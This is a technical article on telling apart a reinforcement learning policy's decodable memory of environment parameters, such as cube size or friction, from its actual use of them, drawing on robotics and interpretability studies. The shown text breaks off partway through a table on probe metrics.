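# Testing whether a reinforcement learning policy uses an environment parameter that can be decoded from its memory

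## What it means for a policy to encode a parameter and to use it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The result is a *policy*, a neural network that turns a robot's or game character's observations into its next action. Many policies also have a *memory*, a list of numbers that the network updates at every time step and uses as input at the next. Researchers have often found that a second model can predict hidden properties of the environment, such as the friction of the floor, from this list. Different experiments are needed to test whether the policy's actions depend on the information about friction in its memory.

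*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya et al., 2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. At each step the network received the goal and noisy measurements of the fingertips, the cube's position and orientation, and the angles of its faces, but no measurement of the cube's size. Its memory was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1,024 units, each with a hidden value and a cell value. Fingers stop sooner when they close on a larger cube, so the sequence of observations depends on the cube's size, and the memory that the network computes from that sequence can too.

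Size is here an *environment parameter*: a property of the environment that the policy does not observe directly and that usually stays constant within an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. The OpenAI team trained the policy entirely in simulation and drew a new size for each episode (by the end of training, between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres), along with new values for gravity, the cube's mass and much else. This practice is *domain randomization*. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write its goal as an average. With θ for the environment parameter and J(π, θ) for the reward that policy π collects where the parameter is θ, training maximizes

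J(π) = E[ J(π, θ) ], with θ drawn at random from p(θ).

A policy can score well on this average without adapting. A *robust* policy behaves the same way whatever the parameter's value and performs adequately across all values, while an *adaptive* policy changes its behaviour to suit the value. The objective rewards either kind if it scores well, and has no term for what the memory represents.

To find out what the memory holds, researchers freeze the policy, run it in many simulated environments with known parameters, save the memory, and train a separate model, a *probe*, to predict the parameter from it. Akkaya and colleagues did this, and their probe distinguished larger-than-average from smaller-than-average cubes more than 80 percent of the time. They also wiped the memory in the middle of simulated runs, and the time per cube flip jumped and then came down again. So the robot hand's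 behaviour depended on its memory, and its memory contained information about the cube's size, but the behaviour may not have depended on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists the claim that a model uses a property among the inappropriate conclusions to draw from a probe.

### Two definitions

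Write h for the memory at some time step, o for the current observation and a for the action. Decodability is a statistical relation between h and θ. Its usual measure is mutual information, which Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used to track what recurrent networks store during reinforcement learning:

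I(h; θ) = ∫∫ p(h, θ) log [ p(h, θ) / ( p(h) p(θ) ) ] dh dθ

The mutual information between memory and parameter is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines probing as estimating this quantity. A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. For example, if θ is equally likely to be "large" or "small", its entropy is one bit. A probe that is right 80 percent of the time leaves at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty about θ, so the memory carries at least 0.28 bits of information about it.

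The condition I(h; θ) > 0 is easy to satisfy, though. The network computes its memory from the history of observations and actions, and nearly any parameter that affects the robot's motion leaves some information about itself in that history. The memory cannot contain more information about θ than the history does. In practice, *decodable* means that a probe can predict the parameter from the memory in environments on which the probe did not train, which is a slightly stronger condition.

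Use is a causal relation between the content of the memory and the action. Let h̃ be a copy of h in which only the part that carries θ is different. The policy uses the information if

p(a | o, do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(a | o, h)

where do(·), a notation from the study of causality, means that the experimenter sets the memory to h̃ from outside instead of waiting for it to arise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw the same line for language models. If an internal state predicts whether a model will refuse a request, one may say that refusal is decodable there. To say that changing the state changes refusal, one has to change it, and even then the claim covers only the conditions of the test.

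The inequality is too weak to capture what people mean by "use", because almost any damage to a memory will change the actions. The actions must also change in the right way. Turning "small cube" into "large cube" should make the fingers open wider, about as they do around a large cube. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call this property intervention faithfulness and measure it as the squared difference between the output after the change and the output that the new value ought to produce. The correct output can be computed exactly in one of their test systems, but for a robot hand the nearest substitute is the policy's own behaviour in a simulation with a large cube. In an LSTM, the cell values reach the action only through a gate, so information can have no effect on the present action but affect actions a second later. For this reason, a must also include the actions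 that follow. Use is also relative to a task, as in Harding's (2023) criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. A hand might use the cube's size when it flips the cube and ignore it when it rotates a face.

It is hard to identify the part of a memory that carries θ, because the parts are not labelled. Experimenters can sometimes at least separate the dimensions that matter to the task from those that don't. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a navigation policy that started from an injected, already converged memory state typically needed about 50 steps to converge. Randomizing the memory dimensions that a correlation analysis had ranked highest raised this to about 250 steps, the same as without the injected state. The uncorrelated dimensions were irrelevant to the task. This is evidence that the policy uses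 the highest-ranked dimensions, although the experiment links them to success at navigation and not to a named parameter such as friction.

### Why a decodable parameter may go unused

The simplest reason a memory can encode a parameter that the policy doesn't use is that the memory compresses recent history, which contains traces of the parameter. The best evidence comes from *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues, 2020), which trained LSTM walking policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Some policies trained with 61 dynamics parameters randomized, and others trained in one fixed simulation. For each policy tested, the paper fitted a decoder to 40,000 memory states and checked it on 10,000 more. For most parameters, the decoder did no better on the policies trained with randomization. Joint mass never varied in the fixed simulation,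 so training there cannot have taught a policy to respond to it, yet the decoder could still estimate it approximately. The paper attributes this to compression, which makes sense because a memory that holds recent joint commands and the movements that followed them implicitly holds how heavy and how stiff the joints are.

The result was different for the forward-backward position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which they had randomized most aggressively. The decoder's average error for this parameter was 30.8 percent with randomization and 62.4 percent without. They concluded that the policies had learned to be robust to mass and damping, but could not be robust across so wide a range of centres of mass and had to infer the value. That is plausible, but the evidence comes only from probes, since nobody changed the centre-of-mass information in the memory and tested how Cassie walked.

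Networks can encode irrelevant information, even pure noise. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a small recurrent network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c from the network's internal state with accuracy well above chance. When they shrank that state, probe accuracy fell but task accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation. A robot-hand policy with 1,024 LSTM units presumably has plenty of spare capacity.

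A parameter can also enter the memory through the robot's own behaviour, because policies act in a *closed loop*, where each action changes what the policy observes next. A heavier cube makes the fingers sag, so a memory that tracks finger positions to keep its grip also encodes the weight, even if no later computation treats it as weight. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives an exact example in a task where an agent must collect a key before it reaches a door. On its habitual path, the agent always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, so the location alone reveals the hidden variable, and the reward there is +1. If an experimenter places the agent at location 6, it may or may not have the key, and the reward may be +1 or −1. A probe trained on the policy's own runs gets data only from the habitual path. In a related result, Lambrechts and colleagues found that the memory of their recurrent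 agents carried less information about the hidden state as they mixed more random actions into the runs.

Training can leave information in a policy's memory that the task does not require. Lambrechts and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it had to remember a sign from the start while moving down a long corridor, and they included up to four randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task. The memory's information about these variables fell during training and was still falling long after the agent had reached the best possible policy. With four such variables, the memory held more information about them than about the relevant ones, largely because there was much more to know about them. Information can also come from earlier training. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence-reading networks only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help with the task.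 A probe for tense scored 83 percent, the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. When they replaced the pretrained word representations at the input with random ones, the probe's score dropped to about 61 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent.

Policies can have training histories of this kind too. Akkaya and colleagues rarely trained from scratch. They continued the same training for months over a widening range of environments, and started new networks by having them imitate old ones. A parameter that the policy used early in training could stay in its memory after the policy had learned to act without it. This is an inference from the results above. To demonstrate it directly, someone would need to follow a single policy through training and test at several stages whether it uses the parameter.

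Most of these findings date from 2022 or earlier and concern small networks, but newer work on other kinds of model has produced similar results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many task variables from recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but deleting the directions the probes had found harmed performance about as much as deleting random ones. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth in a language model need not be the ones that drive its answers.

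### Information that a policy uses and a probe misses

A network can also depend on information that a simple probe reads poorly, because the information has a complicated form or is spread over many units. Or a probe can find a copy of the information other than the one the network uses. Emneby and colleagues probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of famous people. A standard least-squares probe predicted the years best, but swapping two people's values along its direction left the model's answers as far from the swapped-in decade as making no change (a squared error of 13.7). A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted less well, but the same swap along its direction cut the error to 7.1. Testing only the first probe's direction would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model did not use birth year.

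Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a single network. They started with a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them layer by layer, and trained it further to count from 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid. They made 100 images for each count, and the network reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test images. The network keeps one vector per patch and a summary vector, the CLS token, from which it computes its answer.

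For each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could recover the count from a given vector, and whether copying that vector from a run on one image into a run on another changed the answer to match the first image. One pair consisted of an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed, and they copied the vector of the object present in both. In the middle layers, copying it from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1, although the probe could recover the count only weakly from object patches at that depth. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count from those patches with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90 percent by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the last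 few layers.

| What Huang and Chang tested | Probe recovers the count? | Copying changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object patches, final layers | over 90% | no |
| CLS token, middle layers | over 90% | no |
| CLS token, final layers | about 90% or more | yes |

The same pattern appeared across 20 image pairs. With more objects, the copied vectors changed the answer only slightly. A patch from a three-object image raised a count of 1 to 2, but never to 3. So the middle-layer patches carry some information about the total but not the total itself, which fits the weak probe result. The study covers one network on one artificial task, and it describes its explanation as preliminary. The explanation is that the middle layers are still moving count information from the patches into the CLS token.

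For a recurrent policy, time is the natural counterpart of depth. A parameter may be easy to decode from the memory at one step but gone before it could change an action, or it may affect an action while it is only partly encoded and hard to decode. Probing and intervening at a single, arbitrary time step could therefore easily detect the encoding but miss the use, or the reverse.

### The order of the tests

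No single experiment covers all of this. Those that take the least work should come first, because their results can make the harder ones unnecessary. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar progression for probing in general, from controlled probes to interventions.

1. Run the policy at different values of the parameter and compare what it does. If its behaviour hardly varies, it is robust, and there is little for a belief about the parameter to explain. If it does vary, the cause may still be the current observation and not the memory.
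2. Train a probe on the memory. Success in new environments shows that the parameter is decodable. Failure does not show that the information is absent.
3. Repeat the probe with random labels and with simpler inputs. This shows whether the score comes from the policy's memory or from the probe's own capacity to learn.
4. Compare linear and nonlinear probes. The comparison gives a first idea of the form the information takes, and a linear probe also supplies a direction in the memory to intervene on.
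5. Delete the information from the memory (a *removal*). If performance drops by more than it does after an equally large deletion in a random direction, the policy probably depended on what the experimenter deleted. If nothing changes, the policy may hold a second copy elsewhere.
6. Replace the value in the memory with another one (an *edit*), or copy the memory in from a run in a different environment (a *swap*). If the hand now handles a small cube as it would a large one, that is the most direct evidence of use, for that parameter, at that time step, in the environments tested.

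## Checking first whether behaviour depends on the parameter

The easiest tests need only a few batches of simulated runs, with no probe or saved memory states. They can reveal two cases in which a parameter decoded from the memory is only a by-product. In the first, the best action is the same at every value of the parameter, so the policy gains nothing from estimating it. In the second, the best action varies, but the policy has learned one compromise for all values.

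One can put a number on what an estimate could be worth. In the notation of the previous section, compare

V_told = E[ max over π of J(π, θ) ]

V_fixed = max over π of E[ J(π, θ) ]

V_told is the average return when the best policy is chosen separately for each value of θ, and V_fixed is the highest average return from a single policy used for all values. V_told − V_fixed is never negative, and it is zero when one policy is best for every θ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand holds a cube that is equally likely to be light or heavy. A gentle grip earns 10 with the light cube but drops the heavy one and earns 0, while a firm grip earns 9 with either. A policy that knows the weight averages 9.5, and one that always grips firmly averages 9. The best grip depends on the weight, but knowing the weight adds only 0.5 to the average, and training may never produce a policy that uses it.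 If the firm grip earned 6, knowing the weight would add 2.

Robust policies usually lose some performance by compromising. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that training over a wide range can favour cautious actions that work tolerably for many simulated robots but are best for none. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in forward speed was 0.201 m/s after training with a moderate range of parameters, 0.265 m/s with a wide range and 0.345 m/s with a narrow one. Sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the three, so the loss from compromising depends on which behaviour one measures.

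An adaptive policy avoids the compromise by inferring the current condition from recent history. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that people who reuse such a policy's runs as training data save the inferred condition with every recorded action. Two identical observations can call for different actions, and only the parameter explains the difference. If the record doesn't show that a load was heavy, a policy trained on it can learn to use the heavy-load action under lighter loads too.

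### Comparing behaviour across parameter values

The simplest test is to run the frozen policy many times at each of several values of the parameter, keeping the random seeds and everything else the same. The experimenter then compares the behaviour that the parameter should affect, such as grip force for mass or stride for friction. If nothing changes, even at the extremes of the training range, the investigation can stop.

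A positive result is harder to interpret. In *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered hand in simulation to spin objects on its fingertips. Average commanded torque rose almost linearly with the object's mass, and they concluded that the policy behaves differently for different weights. But the policy outputs target joint positions, and a separate controller converts the gap between target and actual positions into torque. A heavier object pushes the fingers further from their targets, so torque would rise somewhat even if the policy issued identical targets.

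Feedback causes this problem in any closed loop, since a heavier object changes the observations and a policy with no memory at all will respond to those. A tighter version of the test holds the current observation fixed and asks whether

p(a | o, θ) ≠ p(a | o)

For a policy without memory the two sides are equal, because its action depends only on the observation. If knowing θ improves a prediction of the action even when the observation is known, then the action depends on something in the memory that varies with θ. This may not be an estimate of θ. For example, a policy controlling a robot hand may remember how fast the fingers were moving, and those speeds will differ between heavy and light cubes.

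### Comparing returns with an informed policy and a memoryless one

We cannot compute V_told and V_fixed exactly for a real robot task, but we can train policies whose returns approximate them. An informed policy receives the true θ as an extra input, and a memoryless policy receives neither θ nor any history. If the informed policy's return is clearly higher, knowing θ helps on this task, and the return of the policy under study should fall between the two.

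A policy with memory need not perform as well as one that is given the parameter. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship. An agent that sees only whether its last shot hit sets the baseline. An agent that sees a grid of all its past hits and misses has all the information a perfect memory could hold. An agent that sees the ships themselves sets an upper limit that is often out of reach. A walking policy that is given the friction before its first step is like the agent that sees the ships, while a policy with memory has to find out the friction by walking.

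A small gap is also ambiguous. Tao and colleagues note that the hidden information may matter little, or something else, such as the network's size or the training settings, may be limiting performance. In simulated robot tasks with some sensor readings hidden, recurrent agents often beat memoryless agents that had all the readings. Adding memory changes how well a network trains, even when there is nothing to remember.

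Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate the two effects with pairs of games that differ only in whether part of the state is hidden. They define

Gap = J(memory, state visible) − J(memory, state hidden)

Bias = J(memory, state visible) − J(no memory, state visible)

so that the return of a memory policy on the hidden version equals J(no memory, state visible) + Bias − Gap. Two of their memory designs earned nearly identical returns on the hidden versions, 0.469 and 0.471. The design with 0.469 had a gap 0.090 smaller and a bias 0.091 more negative, so it was better at recovering the hidden state and worse at everything else, and the two differences cancelled.

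Their method also applies to an environment parameter θ. One trains four policies, with and without memory, and with and without θ among the observations. If memory raises the return by about as much when θ is visible as when it is hidden, then memory helps for some other reason. If most of the gain disappears when θ is visible, memory probably helped by letting the policy infer θ or something equivalent to it. This comparison shows what the task rewards and what training tends to produce, but it is weaker evidence about the particular policy one wants to examine.

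*Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes the comparison unusually clean, because its policy receives the estimate of the environment as an explicit input instead of encoding it in a recurrent memory. Training a 12-kilogram, four-legged robot took two phases. In the first, an encoder compressed 17 numbers available only in simulation (the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, friction and terrain height) into a vector of 8, and a policy learned to walk with that vector as an input. In the second, an adaptation module learned to estimate the same 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

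Qi and colleagues applied the same method to their robot hand. Both studies are old now, but *Physical AI* still presents the approach as a standard alternative to plain randomization. The table shows their simulation results, measured by success rate for the legged robot and rotation reward for the hand.

| Policy | Kumar and colleagues: success | Qi and colleagues: rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
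| Receives the true environment vector | 76.2% | 233.7 |
| Estimates the vector from recent history | 73.5% | 222.3 |
| Robust, trained without the vector | 62.4% | 176.1 |
| Estimates the physical quantities directly | 56.5% | 174.4 |
| Estimate removed (robot) or frozen at the first step (hand) | 52.1% | 90.9 |

In both studies the adaptive policy recovered about 80 percent of the gap between the robust policy and the informed one. The loss from disabling the estimate was larger than the gain from having it. The legged robot lost 21.4 points without its adaptation module, but with the module it had been only 11.1 points better than a robust policy that never had one. A policy that has learned to rely on an input does badly when the input is removed, so disabling the input measures dependence, and measuring benefit requires a comparison with a policy trained without it.

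The conditions of the legged test favoured adaptation. Kumar and colleagues redrew the environment parameters with a probability of 0.01 at every step, or about once a second, from a somewhat wider range than in training. The real robot walked on an ordinary wooden floor without its adaptation module, but the module mattered on more difficult ground and under load. With payloads above 8 kilograms, the robot without the module mostly stayed upright but stopped moving forward, whereas the robot with it carried up to 12 kilograms.

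These results don't isolate the effect of friction or any other single parameter. The 8 numbers mix all 17 parameters, so removing the module removes information about all of them. The policies that estimated the physical quantities directly also did worse than those that estimated the compressed vector, so a policy can adapt well without containing an accurate value for friction.

### Changing the parameter in mid-episode

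A policy that acts on an estimate of an environment parameter should need time to revise that estimate when the parameter changes. Akkaya and colleagues based their perturbation experiments on this prediction, before probing the memory of the policy that controlled their robot hand. The results date from 2019, but few later studies have tested a recurrent policy as thoroughly.

They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times, and timed each flip. The first flip took longest, and the time then fell by roughly 1.6 seconds to about 4 seconds per flip. Failures were also most common early on. After the 10th and the 30th flip, they disturbed the trial in one of three ways: they reset the memory, redrew all the randomized physical parameters while leaving the cube, the hand and the memory as they were, or disabled a random joint.

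When the physics changed, the time per flip jumped and then came down again, as predicted. The hand was also more likely to drop the cube after the change than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information, as one would expect if the content of the policy's memory affects its behaviour.

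Disabling a joint caused a sharp rise in failures that slowly faded. Trials in which the joint was broken from the start improved over all 50 flips, and trials in which it broke midway never quite caught up. The team offers two explanations. The memory may have locked in information from when the hand was intact, or the trials with the joint broken from the start may have done better because they had at least ten more flips to learn about the fault. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

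The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in difficult environments would end early and drop out, leaving easier ones, and even a policy that could not adapt would seem to get faster. Anyone who repeats the test needs the same restriction and should also report the failures, as this team did.

Some of the extra 1.6 seconds per flip at the start comes from a poor grip on the cube rather than a poor estimate of the physics. Each trial began with the cube in a random position, and resetting the policy's memory increased the time per flip by much less than 1.6 seconds. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the hand already having the cube in a good position by the 10th flip.

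Kumar and colleagues had a real robot, its feet covered in plastic, walk across an oiled plastic sheet. It succeeded in 90 percent of runs. In the run they plotted, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight estimated numbers shifted. The stride cycle then returned roughly to its normal length and the knee torque settled slightly higher, but the two numbers stayed at their new values while the ground was still slippery. The pattern was similar when they threw a 5-kilogram payload onto the robot's back mid-run.

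The estimate stayed shifted after the gait recovered, which suggests that it was not merely registering a disturbed gait. But the plot shows only two of the eight components, for one run. It also cannot show that the shift in the estimate caused the rise in torque, since slipping feet and a heavier body would change the torque through the joint controllers anyway.

Mid-episode changes generally have this weakness, because a robust policy will also stumble when the floor turns to ice and recover as feedback restores a steady gait. Three additions would make the test more specific. The first is changing one parameter at a time, whereas Akkaya and colleagues redrew all of them together. The second is running a memoryless policy through the same change, to measure how long recovery takes with feedback alone. The third is comparing the behaviour after recovery with that of runs that had the new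 value from the beginning, because an adaptive policy should converge to the same behaviour in both.

### Resetting, freezing or corrupting the memory

The remaining test changes the memory and not the environment. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a controller that walks a simulated humanoid and has 3,609 recurrent units, labelled after neurons in a fruit fly. The controller succeeded in 19 of 21 combinations of terrain and speed. With its memory set to zero before every action, it succeeded in none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

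This shows that the controller cannot walk without its memory, and the paper claims no more than that. It is not evidence that the memory holds an estimate of the terrain. The robot also fell on flat ground, where there was nothing to infer. The controller has no direct reading of the body's forward speed, so it may well have to work that out from past observations. And a reset at every step changes the arithmetic of the network itself. Each unit updates as

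new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × input

with α between 0.15 and 0.71, depending on the unit. If the old value is always zero, a unit never rises above 15 to 71 percent of the level it would reach under a steady input. The output would be too weak even if the memory had nothing to remember.

A whole-memory reset deletes the speed of the body, the phase of the gait, the last few commands and any estimate of the environment, all at once. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example small enough to work through. A system has a single number x as its state, and

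x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

where u is the action and the hidden parameter a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, x grows by 10 percent a step. A memoryless rule u = k·x gives x(t+1) = (a + k)·x(t), which shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1 that requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1 a k between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k works for both. But the rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), which remembers one past state, stabilizes both systems. In each case x shrinks by at least about 15 percent a step in the long run.

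If this memory is reset at every step, the system becomes unstable, just as the humanoid fell over. Yet the rule is the same for both values of a and never estimates it. When random disturbances drive the system, the remembered state x(t−1) has the same distribution for both values, so a probe that sees only the memory can do no better than guess. A probe that also sees x(t) would do much better, because successive states tend to have the same sign when a is positive and opposite signs when it is negative. The comparison with an informed policy does reveal the difference, because a controller that knows a can cancel its effect with u = −a·x, and x then has about a sixth of the variance it has under the fixed rule.

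Corrupting a policy's memory can also alter its behaviour when the memory is of no use to it. Wang, He and colleagues examined trained policies in games where the current frame contains everything relevant, so past frames should have no influence. In every memory design they tried, the policies' estimates of future reward still depended on old frames. Adding noise to a single past frame, or shuffling the opening of the episode, could change the policy's actions much later.

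Corruption is more informative when the experimenter knows what the corrupted part represents. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid policy that receives a height map of the surrounding ground as a separate input. They froze the policy, altered only the map, and measured how often the robot completed slopes, boxes and stairs in simulation.

| Height map | Terrain trials completed |
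|---|---|
| Correct | 94.0% |
| 200 milliseconds late | 83.1% |
| All zeros | 69.2% |
| Heights shuffled between positions | 58.1% |

The shuffled map contains the same heights in the wrong places, and it did more harm than no map, so the policy doesn't merely need some plausible signal on that input. Shifting the map also moved the point at which the robot lifted its foot. This result comes closest to the previous section's definition of use, because the behaviour changed in the direction that the altered information implied.

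The same study trained another policy with the same design and map, but rewarded it for copying the original human motion even where the terrain made that impossible. This policy completed only 23.4 percent of the terrain trials, and zeroing its map had almost no effect on its performance. It received the map at every step but had not learned to use it.

The height map is easier to test than a memory because it has its own input channel, which carries nothing else. In a recurrent policy, an estimate of friction shares its units with speed and gait phase. Deleting only the parameter requires the methods in the later section on removal, but one way to make a cruder test more specific is to reset the memory at several values of θ and compare how much performance drops. If the memory contributes an estimate of θ, a reset should do little harm where θ is near its training average, which is the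 sensible guess for a policy with no information about θ, and more harm at the extremes. If the drop is the same everywhere, it probably comes from losing information about speed or gait phase.

The other version of the test is to freeze the memory's estimate once it has settled. If the estimate represents a constant property of the environment, freezing it should do little harm until the environment changes. Qi and colleagues froze theirs at the first time step, before the hand had any useful history, so the fall from 222.3 to 90.9 mostly measures the effect of a poor first guess. This version also works best where the estimate is a separate input, as theirs was. Freezing the whole state of an LSTM would stop it from tracking the motion of the fingers, and the hand would probably drop the cube for that reason alone.

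## Training a probe on the policy's memory

Once an experimenter knows that behaviour varies with a parameter, or that the policy fails without its memory, the next step is to train a probe. As described in the first section, the experimenter freezes the policy, runs it where the parameter is known, saves the memory, fits the probe and tests it in new environments. The choices made at each step can change the probe's score even though the policy stays the same.

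### Collecting the memory states

The policy's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, because otherwise the probe's errors would train the policy to store the parameter. Some researchers train the policy this way on purpose. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs without cameras. During training, a second network had to reconstruct the robot's speed and the surrounding terrain from the policy's internal state, and its errors adjusted the policy as well. A high probe score on such a policy partly confirms that this training worked, whereas a high score on a policy trained only for reward shows that the parameter can be decoded without such training.

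The environments should cover the whole range on which the policy trained, and the probe's accuracy also depends on which other parameters vary. Akkaya and colleagues trained their robot hand with Rubik's cubes of 36 to 158 grams and gravity of 6 to 14 m/s². A cube at rest presses on the fingers with a force equal to its mass times gravity, so a 50-gram cube at 14 m/s² and a 100-gram cube at 7 m/s² press equally hard. A probe for mass could therefore do badly on a memory that contains an excellent estimate of weight. If the experimenter holds gravity fixed while collecting the data, the same memory will seem to contain the mass, because weight is then proportional to mass.

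It therefore helps to probe for a quantity that the policy's observations can determine. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) wanted one policy that could fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses between 20 grams and 5 kilograms, trained a separate policy for each with reinforcement learning, then trained a single recurrent policy to imitate all 1,000. This policy has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers. They point out that the policy needs to infer only the properties that affect how a drone responds to commands, and these are often ratios. They probed for the thrust-to-weight ratio, the rotors' maximum thrust divided by the drone's weight.

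The experimenter must also decide which numbers count as the memory. For the robot hand's LSTM, Akkaya and colleagues gave their probe the sum of the hidden and cell values, z = h + c. This halves the number of inputs but loses information, because a unit with h = 0.3 and c = 0.5 has the same z as one with h = 0.1 and c = 0.7. Concatenating the hidden and cell values avoids this loss, so the parameter may be decodable from them even if a probe fails on the sum.

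A recurrent network updates its memory with the current observation before it chooses an action, so a state saved after the update mixes that observation with information carried over from earlier steps. Saving the state before the update makes it possible to measure only the carried-over information.

### Splitting the data by environment

An environment parameter is constant within an episode, so every memory state from one episode has the same label. States from neighbouring steps are also nearly identical. If an experimenter holds out a random fifth of all the saved states for testing, a test state from the middle of an episode has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having at least one neighbour in the training set. The probe has then trained on a near-copy of the test state with the correct label. A flexible probe can therefore score well by recognizing episodes, even if the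 memory contains nothing general about the parameter.

The example code in *TorchRL PPO Action Probing*, a tutorial for the tdhook software library, shuffles the time steps, then trains on 80 percent of them and tests on the other 20 percent. This is less of a problem for the tutorial because it probes for the policy's actions, which change from step to step. Reusing the code to probe for friction, which stays constant within an episode, would inflate the score.

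Splitting by episode isn't enough either if several episodes share an environment. Eschmann and colleagues ran 100 new episodes for each of their 1,000 quadrotors, split the data 80 to 20, and fitted a linear probe. It predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio with a mean squared error of 0.047 and an R² of 0.949, where R² is the share of the variation in the ratio that the predictions account for. The paper does not specify whether the 20 percent consists of quadrotors, episodes or time steps, so it is unclear whether this result has the same problem. The instructions published with the code, rl-tools' *A Foundation Policy for Quadrotor Control*, cover flying and retraining the policy but not the probe.

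The two scores weakly suggest that the test set consisted of held-out quadrotors. Together they imply that the ratios in the test set had a variance of about 0.92, whereas uniform draws from the training range of 1.5 to 5 have a variance of 1.02. A sample of 1,000 quadrotors would seldom have a variance that low, but a sample of 200 fairly often would. Episodes of unequal length could also explain the lower variance.

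The split probably matters little here, because a linear probe on 16 numbers has only 17 coefficients, too few to memorize 1,000 different ratios. The probe that Akkaya and colleagues used on the robot hand had one hidden layer of 64 units on 1,024 inputs, or about 65,700 weights, which is enough to memorize many environments. They tested it on a new set of environments with newly drawn parameter values, so memorized labels could not have helped. The next two sections cover the controls that a probe needs even after a correct split, and the choice between linear and nonlinear probes.

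The policy had also trained on the quadrotors in the probing data. A stricter test would use drones that are new to both the policy and the probe, such as the default drone in a simulator where Eschmann and colleagues flew the policy. That drone has a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, far above the training maximum of 5. The policy kept it stable but with a substantial altitude error, and tracked trajectories very well once they capped the ratio at 5. Running the probe on the uncapped drone would show whether the estimate in memory stops near 5 or continues towards 12.

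### Accuracy, R² or bits

Akkaya and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the parameter was above or below its average. Accuracy on this two-way choice is easy to understand, but chance is 50 percent only if half the environments fall above the average. The same hand also learned the simpler task of turning a plain block to a target orientation. For that task, the team drew the block's mass uniformly from 23 to 179 grams and gave 78 grams as the average. About 65 percent of those blocks are heavier than 78 grams, so a probe that always answers "above" would be right that often. For the Rubik's cube, the same calculation gives 56 percent.

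The probes scored 50 to 60 percent on mass, which is no better than a constant answer on the published ranges. Akkaya and colleagues also concluded that the policy for the block stores more information about mass than the policy for the Rubik's cube, but a constant answer also scores higher on the block than on the cube. Reporting the score of the best constant answer next to the probe's would show whether the probe does better.

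A regression probe predicts the value itself, and its usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(θ − θ̂)² / Σ(θ − θ̄)²

where θ̂ is the prediction and θ̄ is the average over the test environments. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. The score depends on the range as well as on the error. The quadrotor probe's typical error was about 0.22, the square root of 0.047, which is small against a range of 1.5 to 5. If the test drones had ratios only between 3 and 3.5, the same error would give an R² of about −1.3.

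Bits make it possible to compare parameters measured in different units. If the parameter and the prediction follow a joint normal distribution, the three scores convert into one another:

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√R²) / π

| R² | Accuracy on "above or below average" | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
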